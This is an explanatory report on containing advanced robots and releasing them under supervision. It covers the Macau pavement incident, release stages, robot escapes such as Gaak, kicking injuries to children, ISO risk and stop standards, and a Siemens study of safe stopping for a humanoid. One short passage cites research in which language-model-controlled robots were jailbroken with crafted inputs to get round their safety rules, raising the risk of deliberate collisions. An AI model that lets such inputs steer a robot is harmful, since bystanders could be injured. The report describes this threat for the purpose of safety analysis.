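# Containment and supervised release of advanced robots: risks, methods and legal constraints

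## What it means to contain a robot and to release it under supervision

Containment means the physical, technical and organisational measures that keep a robot, and the harm it can do, within a defined space. Supervised release means running the robot outside a controlled facility under stated limits, with a person responsible for watching and stopping it. A controlled facility is a laboratory, test cell or closed site where the operator sets the safety rules and decides who may enter. Manufacturers have fenced off industrial arms for decades, and carmakers have long tested prototypes on private tracks. The same questions of containment and supervision apply to walking robots, delivery robots, driverless cars and drones in places that nobody can fence off. A minor incident in Macau in March 2026 shows how easily a robot can end up in such a place.

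### A test on the pavement in Macau

At about nine in the evening on 5 March, a woman in her seventies paused in a narrow pedestrian lane in the Patane district to look at her phone, and a humanoid robot stopped behind her. Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reports that the robot's lights alarmed her when she turned round. She shouted at it, a crowd gathered, and a video spread online. The robot had not touched her, but she felt unwell and went to hospital, which discharged her early the next morning.

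The robot's operator, a man in his fifties who worked for a tutoring centre, told the police that he was conducting a test and that commercial promotions would follow, according to Lusa's *Macau* (2026). The police asked him to be more aware of his surroundings in future, and the woman pressed no charges. Officers led the robot away and then returned it to the man, who was nearby, as Mok reported in *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau*. Social media users joked that the officers had "arrested" it.

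The head of the centre that employs him described the evening differently, as a demonstration, and had scheduled three promotional outings with the robot that week, according to International Business Times UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman*. Bug's *Policija u Macau privela* adds that similar promotions had been running for about half a year. A laboratory test normally ends with someone reviewing the results and deciding whether the machine may go further. The test in Patane took place during a promotional campaign that was already under way, among the people a test should protect. Neither the operator nor the centre has described a decision to release the robot, or any limits on the time of day, the width of the street or the distance from pedestrians.

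The centre's head told reporters that the robot had obstacle avoidance, that it was running on a mix of programmed movement and remote control, and that staff were supervising it. These precautions may all have worked as intended. The robot halted and did not walk into the woman, who was frightened by finding it there at all. The definition of containment therefore covers the harm a robot can do as well as the robot itself. Two legislators, Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng, later called Macau's rules inadequate and asked for mandatory registration, liability insurance, prior notice and better on-site supervision, Macau Daily Times reported. But the centre said it already had staff on site, and more staff would have changed little without a rule to enforce, such as a minimum distance from anyone who has not yet noticed the robot.

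### What a robot consists of

A robot is a programmed machine that moves itself or other objects with some degree of autonomy. This is close to the definition in ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary. The robot's sensors (cameras, microphones, gauges in the joints) measure its surroundings and its posture. Control software uses those measurements to estimate where the robot is and what is near it, selects a movement, and sends commands to the actuators (the motors or hydraulic cylinders that move the joints). The sensors then measure the result and the loop repeats, often hundreds of times a second in a walking robot.

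In teleoperation, a person sends some, but rarely all, of a robot's commands over a communications link, usually radio. When an operator pushes a joystick forward to make a walking robot advance, software on board still places each foot and keeps the robot balanced. The robot can therefore stumble or step on someone's toe without any such command from the operator. If the stop command travels over the same radio link as the other commands, a lost connection also prevents the operator from stopping the robot remotely.

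The Unitree R1, a 1.23-metre-tall humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, has all of these parts. CommentCaMarche's *Vous pouvez maintenant vous offrir un robot humanoïde pour 5 000 euros* lists 26 motorised joints, two cameras for stereo vision, four microphones, onboard voice and image recognition, and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections that let a person steer it.

An AI system that controls a robot is usually called embodied AI. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They place these systems in the overlap between classical robots, such as factory arms with little autonomy, and software agents, such as chatbots that can plan but have no body. They acknowledge that the term is partly a marketing device. A broader definition, covering any AI system that senses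 and acts in the physical world through a machine, is more useful for containment because a robot can injure people even after it has stopped learning.

For now, AI often plays a smaller part in what the public sees humanoid robots do than their looks suggest. Most impressive displays by humanoids follow a preset program or are controlled by a remote operator, and fully automated robots remain rare, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. Anyone judging an incident therefore has to find out whether a program or a person was moving the robot at that moment. The robot in Macau operated in a mixed mode, and the public accounts do not establish which was controlling it during the incident.

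### Five release stages

No test facility fully reproduces the street. Engineers train many robot controllers in simulation, and Perlo and colleagues describe the persistent difficulty of getting these controllers to act as intended in the real world, which roboticists call the reality gap. There is a similar gap between the test hall and the pavement, where people stop without warning and look at their phones. The practical answer is to release the robot in stages. Each release stage has fixed limits on place, speed, people and supervision, and the robot has to pass it before the operator relaxes those limits.

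| Release stage | Who is exposed | Who can stop the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed cell | Staff who open the cell to load, adjust or repair the machine | Anyone at the stop button; a gate switch halts the machine when the gate opens |
| Closed site | Staff, and visitors whom the operator has admitted and briefed | Staff nearby, with a button on the robot or a handheld transmitter |
| Public trial with an on-site supervisor | Passers-by who have agreed to nothing, children among them | The supervisor beside the robot |
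| Public operation with a remote supervisor | Passers-by over a wider area, with no staff in sight | The remote supervisor while the link holds; otherwise the robot's own software |
| Operation without continuous supervision | Anyone who comes near, at any hour | The robot's own software; a person only after an alert or a call |

Exposure changes most when a robot moves from a closed site to a public trial. Until then, the operator knows who is near the robot and can give them instructions or protective equipment, or order them to leave. On a pavement, the operator controls only the robot. Safety in a public trial therefore depends mostly on the on-site supervisor, and some lawmakers have begun to require one. National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!* describes a San Mateo County ordinance, in force since 29 October 2026, that requires a trained supervisor on the premises whenever a permitted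 robot works among customers.

When a robot's supervisor is remote, the difficulty lies in stopping the robot. Pavement delivery robots are a familiar example, since their operators generally watch from a control room and send nobody to walk alongside. A command from that room has to cross a network, and it cannot lift a stranded robot out of a wheelchair user's way. Cities have started to address this in their rules. In San José, where two companies had 35 delivery robots between them, officials drafted a pavement speed limit of 5 miles an hour and a duty to remove stuck robots within a "reasonable time", according to World Journal's *聖荷西提新草案 規管送餐機器人*. Glendale, also in California, adopted a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each. According to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, one council member there pressed for shorter deadlines when a robot breaks down, and the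 city can cancel the agreements at 30 days' notice. The Glendale scheme comes close to a full release stage because it caps the number of robots, runs for a fixed time and lets the city withdraw permission.

Robot lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners have worked without continuous supervision for years, at low speed and with little force. Driverless taxis are a more demanding case. Their operators keep staff on call to respond when the car's software sends a request for help, but nobody watches the road the whole time, so the car has to detect its own problems.

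A stage describes an arrangement of machine, place and people, so the same robot can be in a closed site on Monday and a public trial on Tuesday without any change to the robot itself. After a major software update, an operator has good reason to return it to the closed site, since the earlier results came from a machine that behaved differently. By location and staffing, the Macau outing was a public trial with on-site supervision, but no one has reported that the robot went through the preceding stage or that the outing had the limits that define such a trial.

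### Three ways of getting out

A robot can leave a controlled facility because a fault causes it to cross the boundary, because its operator takes it out, or because someone steals it or takes control of it. The measures against these three causes have little in common.

Gaak is the best-known example of a robot crossing its boundary. It was one of 12 small robots in a "survival of the fittest" experiment that began in March 2002 at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, where visitors watched learning machines compete in an arena. Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, reported that Gaak was no longer in the arena when it escaped. Professor Noel Sharkey had left it unattended in a small makeshift paddock for 15 minutes and returned to find that it had forced its way out. It had travelled down an access slope and through the front door, and a visitor nearly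 drove over it at the car park entrance. Sharkey called the robots perfectly harmless but admitted that everyone was surprised that Gaak had found a way out of the building.

In a later account, the University of Oxford's *Escape of the Gaak*, the robot follows a barrier, finds a gap and continues as far as the M1 motorway, a detail absent from the 2002 newspaper report. The paddock was too weak, the route to the front door was passable and nobody was watching. These conditions are enough to explain the escape, since even a robot moving at random will eventually get out of a weak pen. The Oxford text's conclusion that learning machines are unpredictable may be true, but it is not needed to explain what happened. Carelessness also figures in a Russian case from 2016, in which a robot reportedly left its laboratory after an engineer forgot to shut a gate (Perlongo, 2016, *Russian ‘runaway robot’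 causes traffic jam*).

A fifteen-minute delay in noticing an escape matters more when the robot is faster. For example, a robot that walks at one metre per second could be 900 metres away after fifteen minutes, and up to 3.6 kilometres away by the time a one-hour battery runs down. Stronger barriers make an escape less likely, but the search is shorter only if the escape is detected promptly.

When an operator takes a robot out, no barrier fails, because the operator has the key. The operator usually also has a reason, such as a promotion in Macau. In Cologne, police are investigating after a humanoid allegedly touched a passer-by. Deutschlandfunk's *Sexuelle Belästigung?* (2026) reported that the robot belonged to a 16-year-old. Fences and geofences (software boundaries that trigger a warning, a stop or a return) do little against someone entitled to switch them off. Only organisational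 measures apply in such cases, namely a rule about who may authorise an outing and a record of who authorised it.

Newsbeast's *Εργαζόμενοι εστιατορίου σταμάτησαν την απαγωγή ρομπότ συναδέλφου τους, αξίας 18.000 δολαρίων* describes a man's attempt to steal an 18,000-dollar waiter robot from a Vietnamese restaurant in California. He asked to use the toilet twenty minutes before opening time, waited until he was alone, and dragged the robot to the entrance. Staff caught him trying to load it into his car. The owner said the robot's special software would have made it useless anywhere else. A lock of that kind is a containment measure that limits what a thief can do with a robot, even though it does not keep the robot on the premises.

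An attacker may also gain control of a robot without taking it away. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which robots run by language models were vulnerable to jailbreaking, the use of crafted inputs to get round a model's safety rules, and warn that attackers could use it to cause deliberate collisions. The robot may then be exactly where it should be, so a location check would raise no alarm.

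### Humanoids on general sale

Until recently most humanoids belonged to laboratories and companies, which decided whether to take them outside. By late 2026 anyone with about 5,000 euros can buy one. CommentCaMarche lists Unitree's basic R1 at 4,900 dollars and the standard model at 5,900 on AliExpress. In June Unitree cut the starting price in China from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 and offered immediate delivery, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). Local dealers charge more. In Hungary the R1 starts at 3.99 million forints with tax, roughly twice the online price, but customers can also rent it for events, according to PCWPlus' *Megérkezett Magyarországra a Unitree új humanoid robotja, 4 millió forint körül indul*. Someone who rents the robot for a day may operate it in front of a crowd without ever having run one before.

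Analysts cited by Lusa put the world total at only about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, more than 85 per cent of them in China. Unitree alone shipped over 5,500 that year and aims for 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026, according to CommentCaMarche. One manufacturer could therefore add in a year about as many humanoids as existed worldwide the year before. The R1 is not among the most capable robots. It weighs between 25 and 29 kilograms depending on the source, runs for about an hour, and suits enthusiasts, teachers and developers better than households. This limits the damage one machine can do, but doesn't restrict where it goes. Because the R1 supports development and customisation, it may also run software in public that the manufacturer never tested.

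Rules for robots in public places lag behind their use. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) describes regulations that vary by city and responsibilities that are often unclear. It mainly covers companies, which have staff and something to lose. A research institution that wants to take a robot outside must usually satisfy a safety officer and an insurer first. A private buyer who takes an R1 straight from home onto the street skips closed-site testing and starts with the public trial. That buyer is the operator, the supervisor and the only judge of whether the robot is ready.

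## Deciding how much containment a robot needs

A private buyer can judge by instinct whether a robot is ready, but a company or laboratory normally has to write a risk assessment, an estimate of whom the robot could hurt, how badly and how often. Engineers usually follow ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. The result depends on the place as much as on the machine, so an operator who moves a robot from a laboratory to a shopping centre has to repeat the assessment.

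### One robot in two places

Under ISO 12100, the assessor first defines the machine's limits: its purpose, users, operating space and service life. These limits include reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning predictable behaviour that goes against the instructions. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts two early factory deaths, in 1979 and 1981, one of which happened after a worker climbed the fence around a robot. In a shopping centre, the assessor should expect children to hug the robot, teenagers to push it to see whether it falls, and parents to hold a toddler up to it for a photograph.

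Next the assessor lists the hazards in every phase of use, including unloading, charging and repair. For each hazard, the assessor estimates how severe the injury could be and how probable it is. Probability depends on how often people come near, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether someone who sees it coming can get out of the way. If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a fixed order, first by changing the design, such as lowering the robot's weight or speed, then by adding guards and protective devices, and only then by providing warnings and training. The assessor then goes through the list again, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. For example, people can trip over a robot that kneels when they approach.

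The table applies the method to an invented case, and all its entries are illustrative assumptions. A 35 kg humanoid robot works among trained engineers in a laboratory, attached to a slack overhead tether. Its owner then takes it to a shopping centre, where it dances and serves hot drinks with no barrier around it.

| Hazard | Laboratory | Shopping centre | Entries that change |
|---|---|---|---|
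| Fall onto a person | The tether catches the robot and staff stand clear | No tether, and toddlers within reach | Exposure, avoidability |
| Blow from an arm or leg | Lands on an adult's leg or trunk | Lands on a child's face | Severity, exposure, avoidability |
| Crushing in a hand or joint | Staff keep their fingers away | Children hold the robot's hand | Exposure, avoidability |
| Dropped load | Lands on safety shoes | Scalds a child in a pushchair | Severity, exposure, avoidability |
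| Battery fire | Few people, and all know the exit | Smoke in a crowd | Exposure, avoidability |
| Startled bystander | Staff expect the robot | A frail shopper may step back and fall | Severity, exposure, avoidability |
| Hostile takeover | Isolated network, with staff at the stop button | Anyone nearby can reach the radio link | Exposure, avoidability |
| Recording of people | Staff have agreed to the cameras | Shoppers have agreed to nothing | Exposure, avoidability |

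The robot's mass, motors and software are the same in both places, but exposure and avoidability change in every row. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, translates these ratings into a required reliability. Suppose a function slows the robot when someone comes close. If the possible injury is serious but people are rarely near and can usually step aside, the function needs performance level c, which permits fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. If people are near most of the time and have little chance of escape, it needs level e, which is thirty times stricter and permits fewer than one per ten million hours.

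The move also takes away most of the benefit of warnings and training, since the operator cannot brief shoppers and a three-year-old would not follow a briefing. The operator has to rely on design and guards, for example by deleting kicks from the routine and keeping the audience behind a barrier. In *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026), an amusement-park manager says his staff ban large, fast movements when a robot interacts with children, clear the crowd before any big move, and post a safety officer beside the operator at each show. He adds that these precautions are voluntary and that the industry has no common standard, so operators do not know how much is enough.

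### Falls

A humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, which is why cutting the power can make it fall. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International ranks instability as the leading safety concern with humanoids (as Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, puts it, "#1"). The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass:

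E = m × g × h

A 35 kg robot with its centre of mass at an assumed 0.7 metres releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 240 joules, when it falls. The largest humanoids now approach 200 pounds (91 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. A robot of that weight with its centre of mass at an assumed 0.9 metres releases 91 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 800 joules. Both figures are somewhat high for a robot that topples from a standstill, since its centre of mass comes to rest a little above the floor. Walking at one metre a second adds only about 45 joules for the heavier robot.

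The way a robot falls matters too. If the smaller one topples like a rigid pole 1.4 metres long, its head hits the floor at about 6.4 metres a second, faster than a stone dropped from the same height. Designers can avoid this by making the robot fold up as it falls. David Reger, the founder of Neura Robotics, told Mint that his company's 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Agility Robotics' newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Kneeling lowers its centre of mass before a fall begins. Halving that height would halve the energy of a fall, but a 91 kg robot would still release about 400 joules, more than the smaller robot does in a full fall. Dexmate, another manufacturer, replaces legs with a wheeled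 base that holds the battery and electronics.

A robot on the ground can still be dangerous if its motors keep running. Early in 2026 a Unitree G1, a small humanoid of roughly the weight used in the first calculation, lost its balance in front of a crowd and thrashed its limbs after falling. One limb bloodied a man's nose, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). A bystander who instinctively went to help the robot up would come within reach of its limbs.

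### Kicks and collisions

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the Urumqi botanical garden, in Xinjiang, north-west China, when it kicked a boy in the abdomen. The boy doubled over in pain but had no serious injuries, and his parents later went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026). His mother complained that the staff had been slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily report cited in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

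According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a G1, and nobody has established why its kick hit the boy. The operator may have triggered the kick at the wrong moment, or the robot may have drifted from its mark during a preset routine. 中国新闻周刊 reported that many children stood close by and that there was no rigid barrier. A barrier beyond the reach of the robot's leg would have protected the boy in both cases, so the assessor did not need to know which would happen.

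A worse injury had already happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. On 12 November 2025, a remote-controlled robot stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face as she watched with her kindergarten class. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, and doctors could not promise that the scar would heal fully, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. A museum official said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly. Another account, in 中国新闻周刊, adds that the operator was still training and rehearsing.

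Robots can also hit people without kicking them. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. Again, there was no physical barrier. In a shopping mall in Shaanxi, a dancing robot failed to detect a child, hit the child in the face with its arm and kept dancing, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

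Laboratories have such accidents too. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that a G1 copying a person's movements kicked an engineer during a test. But the engineer was an adult who knew a test was under way. Before the robot games in Beijing in August 2026, several humanoids lost control and some ran into barriers. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists property damage and viral videos as the result. Operators should hope for roughly this level of harm when a robot fails.

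### Hazards without a blow

Grippers and joints can crush fingers even at low speed, because a motor strong enough to lift a crate can also crush a hand. A robot carrying a load can also drop it, and a fall usually brings both dangers at once. Damage to a lithium battery can start thermal runaway, a reaction in which one overheating cell ignites the next. This may begin well after the impact, so staff should watch a robot that has fallen hard before they store it indoors. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, landed on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. Sparks can have other causes, but nobody nearby could have told in time whether the battery was on fire.

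The woman in Macau went to hospital although the robot never touched her, so the list of hazards should include fright. It should also include interference with the controls. At a university sports event in Xi'an, a dancing humanoid unexpectedly hugged a student, and OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to interference from drone signals. Nobody was hurt, and nobody had attacked the robot. But if stray radio signals can change what a robot does, an attacker can try to do the same deliberately and choose when to do it. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

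The robot also records everyone in view, because it navigates by camera. Privacy law governs what the operator may do with the images, but the assessor should at least ask whether the robot needs to store them.

### Why limits for factory workers do not fit children

For factory robots that work within touching distance of people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) set limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a worker. The limits draw on an experiment at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. The limit for the abdomen is 110 newtons, about the weight of an 11 kg object, when the robot presses steadily, and twice that for a brief impact. The steady limit for the chest is 140 newtons. Designers must prevent contact with the face, skull and throat wherever reasonably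 practicable. ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications, includes these limits.

A slow arm can meet these limits, but a falling robot would far exceed them. The specification models the abdomen as a spring with a stiffness k of 10 newtons per millimetre. Compressing that spring to the limiting force F of 220 newtons takes F²/2k, or about 2.4 joules. The falling 35 kg robot has a hundred times as much energy. Only part of it would reach a person underneath, but even a tenth would be ten times the limit.

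These limits are also hard to apply to children. The volunteers in Mainz were adults, and researchers cannot easily justify repeating a pain experiment on five-year-olds. Children's bones and organs respond differently to a load, so scaling the adult limits by body weight would be a guess. A robot hand that would touch an adult's hip is also level with a small child's face, where factory designers try to prevent any contact.

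The limits also belong to a different setting, since the ISO 10218 standards cover only industrial environments (DIN, *Robotics*, 2024). For robots that work among the public, the first edition of ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) acknowledged that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions. Until better data exist, an operator has no good basis for calling a blow to a child acceptable and should plan to prevent any such blow.

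### What the revision of ISO 13482 adds

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covered personal care robots, with clauses on navigation errors, stopping and limits to the robot's operating space. Few such robots were in use then, and BSI, the British standards body, cites this lack of practical experience as a reason for the revision. The new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, so a humanoid in a shopping centre falls more clearly within its scope. It also covers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety, meaning how dependably the control system carries out its safety functions. The draft has no requirements for service robots used in road traffic or to carry people, according to CEN's *Robotics* (2024).

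Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticised the revision in May 2026, when it was moving into final approval, in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). In his view, the revision identifies hazards but sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for those that arise from interaction between a person and a robot. The robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next, so measuring the robot alone misses part of the danger. For example, a child may run towards a waving robot.

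The complaint about test methods is only partly fair. A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes safety tests for personal care robots, although BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* says that the manufacturer decides which tests are necessary and may use others. A second companion, ISO/TR 23482-2, contains worked risk assessments for service robots. No ISO standard has its own means of enforcement. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that companies comply because customers or regulators demand certification. Lee is right about the missing criteria, however, because a manufacturer that follows the procedure carefully must still choose for itself how much risk to a child is tolerable.

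### Weighing containment against its costs

Uncertain behaviour is one reason to keep a robot contained. Mint contrasts traditional industrial robots, which follow fixed rules and repeat the same result, with humanoids that use AI and act on statistical likelihoods. A hundred successful runs are therefore weaker evidence about the next run for an AI-controlled robot than for a traditional one. But the argument does not depend on AI. In Xiangyang a person was holding the remote control, and nobody had predicted well enough how close the children would be.

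Consent also matters, because neither shoppers nor passers-by on a pavement have agreed to take part in a test. Pedestrians don't consent to individual cars either, but cars have licensed drivers, road rules and compulsory insurance in most countries, while a humanoid show can open without any equivalent.

The case for caution is strongest where a robot could cause a permanent injury. A company that delays a show by three months for a robot that turns out to be safe loses only those three months, whereas the girl in Xiangyang may have a permanent scar. A lack of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety, because serious accidents can go unreported for months. In July 2026, humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. The girl had been injured eight months earlier, but the press did not report it until August.

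Delaying a robot's release has drawbacks, though. Wei Ding, the chief executive of Noble Machines, argues that a robot improves safety when it replaces someone working next to toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. This is persuasive for mines and factories, but operators mostly control who enters those sites already, so containment need not stop robots from doing this work. Agility's robots already work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, although the cage limits what they can do. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs (2025) that the industry would be stuck until humanoids could leave the work cell. She explained that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping away from people and objects, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. She knew of no humanoid at the time that could safely share a space with people, even on separate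 tasks. Her argument is a good reason for manufacturers to solve this problem, but it doesn't justify letting humanoids out of containment before they have.

The argument that robots need outside data is harder to answer. Lee points out that a home robot will meet children, visitors, pets and clutter every day, and that a robot which is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not really a home robot. Companies reportedly pay people around the world to film their chores, which yields realistic data without exposing anyone to a robot. But the films don't show how people react to a robot, and by Lee's reasoning those reactions are part of the hazard. Some evidence can therefore come only from outside trials. A promotional show for a kindergarten class is a poor way to collect it. The need for this evidence does justify small, supervised trials, beginning with informed adults, in which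 the operator records near misses and stops when they accumulate.

The objection that rules should depend on a robot's mass, speed and use, whatever it looks like, has much in its favour. In 2016 a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall, and a rule for humanoids would not have covered most machines of that kind. Prather proposes classifying robots by physical capability, behaviour, use and exposure to risk. The committee behind ISO 25785-1, a safety standard due in about May 2028, has taken a similar approach. Franklin explained that the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is, so the standard will cover industrial mobile robots that can fall when they lose power, including four-legged and balancing wheeled ones. A slow wheeled robot with a weak grip may need much less containment than a 91 kg walker, but if only the wheeled robot had a head, a rule for humanoids would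 cover it and leave out the walker.

A robot's human shape still affects how people behave around it. Prather notes that people expect safety, intuition and empathy from a robot that acts like a person. A child may hold out a hand to a small humanoid but keep away from a forklift of the same weight. The assessor can record this effect under exposure and foreseeable misuse, and allow more distance around a robot that children will want to approach.

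## Barriers, safe distances and emergency stops inside the facility

In a laboratory or factory, the operator can put a robot behind barriers and stop it whenever someone gets past them. Engineers have used both measures for decades, mostly on machines that stay in place when the power is cut. A walking robot falls over when it loses power, so stopping it safely is harder than fencing it in.

### Fences, doors and tethers

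A fixed guard is a fence or panel that nobody can remove without tools. It must be high enough and far enough from the robot that a person cannot reach over it and the robot's outstretched arm stays inside. A guard around a walking robot must also withstand the robot falling against it.

People still need to get inside the barrier to load parts and make repairs. An interlocked door has a switch that stops the robot when the door opens. If a person could reach the robot before it stops, designers add a lock that keeps the door shut until all movement has stopped. Anyone who goes inside should take the door's key, because a colleague could otherwise close the door and restart the robot.

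Where people often pass through, a light curtain can replace the door. One post sends a row of infrared beams to another, and anything that interrupts a beam triggers a stop. The beam spacing determines the curtain's resolution, which is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. A light curtain does not physically block anyone, so it protects people only if the robot stops before they reach the robot.

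Many laboratories also attach a walking robot by a slack tether to an overhead frame called a support gantry. The tether has to hold much more than the robot's weight. If a 35 kg robot drops 20 centimetres before the tether tightens, and the tether stretches 5 centimetres while stopping it, the average force during the stretch is five times the robot's weight, or about 1,700 newtons. The tether does not restrain the robot's arms and legs, so staff still have to stand clear.

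The emergency stop is a red button on a yellow background. It latches when someone presses it, and releasing it does not restart the machine, which needs a separate reset. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, the button is a supplement to guards and light curtains. This is because it works only if someone notices the danger and can reach it, and a robot can finish a kick before anyone does either.

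### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

Cutting the power to a fixed factory arm puts it in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the machine no longer endangers anyone. The arm is bolted to the floor, and springs close the brakes in its joints as soon as the current stops, so it stays still even if its computer has crashed. Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it can reach and keep a safe state without power.

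Brakes of this kind do not make a walking robot fail-passive. If they locked its joints in mid-stride, the robot would topple, and without brakes its legs would give way when the power went off. It can stand still safely only while its sensors, software and motors keep working. A gantry tether catches the robot when it loses power, so a laboratory can use a Category 0 stop that would be dangerous on an untethered robot.

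Agility Robotics chose a Category 1 stop for its humanoid robot Digit. When someone presses the emergency stop button, the motors stay powered long enough for the robot to stop gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Category 1 then requires the power to go off, so the robot must first reach a posture it can hold without power.

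### How reliable a stop has to be

ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels, from a to e, which cap the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For a stop function, a dangerous failure is one that leaves it unable to stop the machine. Level a requires fewer than one such failure in 10,000 hours, level d fewer than one in a million hours, and level e fewer than one in 10 million.

Engineers calculate the figure from component data. They consider how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously, whether a second channel can stop the machine if the first fails, and what share of faults the system's self-tests detect. They also check whether a single event, such as a voltage surge, could disable both channels. IEC 62061, a parallel standard, uses safety integrity levels (SIL). SIL 3 corresponds to performance level e.

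Digit has a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. A buyer should ask which parts of the robot the rating covers, because a rating for the part that issues a stop command does not extend to the software that keeps the robot upright unless someone has assessed that software too.

### The Siemens study

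In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, four Siemens engineers (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a humanoid's stopping process established methods can cover. They had a Unitree G1 carry a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, a light curtain covered the open side, and the cell had an emergency stop button.

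The stop has three stages: detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain or the button detects the event. A fail-safe controller, an industrial computer built to detect its own faults, evaluates the signal and sends a stop command over a wireless link. The link uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks every message. PROFIsafe also includes a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop if valid messages no longer arrive.

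Control software on the G1's ordinary computer receives the command and directs the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot cannot move again until someone clears the curtain or releases the button, and then acknowledges the stop by hand. The curtain also triggers a stop if the G1 itself walks out of the open side.

Detection and evaluation use certified components, and engineers can assess them with standard calculations. Ding and colleagues cite, as a reference, a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines. In that system, detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, evaluation 5 and reaction 1.45. The total of about 7.4 is far below the limit of 100 for performance level e.

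The reaction in that reference design consists of two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power to the motors. If one sticks, the other still cuts the power. The humanoid cell relies on the G1's own walking software instead of contactors. Nobody has established how often this software fails dangerously or how many of its faults the robot detects. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They claim no performance level for the whole cell and have not yet recalculated the figures for its detection and evaluation.

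Testing alone could hardly close this gap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot meets level e, an operator would need about 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That would take a single robot some 3,400 years, and the operator would have to start again after a change to the walking software. Certification therefore has to rest on an argument based on the design, as it does for contactors, but no standard yet describes how to make that argument for balancing software.

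The category of the stop is also unsettled. Ding and colleagues compare it only tentatively to Category 1, because they have not verified whether and when the power goes off. The power is on while the robot balances. If it stays on, the stop belongs to Category 2, which the rules do not accept for an emergency stop.

How quickly the G1 can stop also depends on where its feet are when it receives the command. It can slow down quickly if both feet are on the floor, but if one is in the air, it must first put that foot down where the leg can absorb its momentum. Braking too hard can make it fall.

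### Twelve lost connections

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the G1 robot loses contact with the safety controller. They broke contact in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling.

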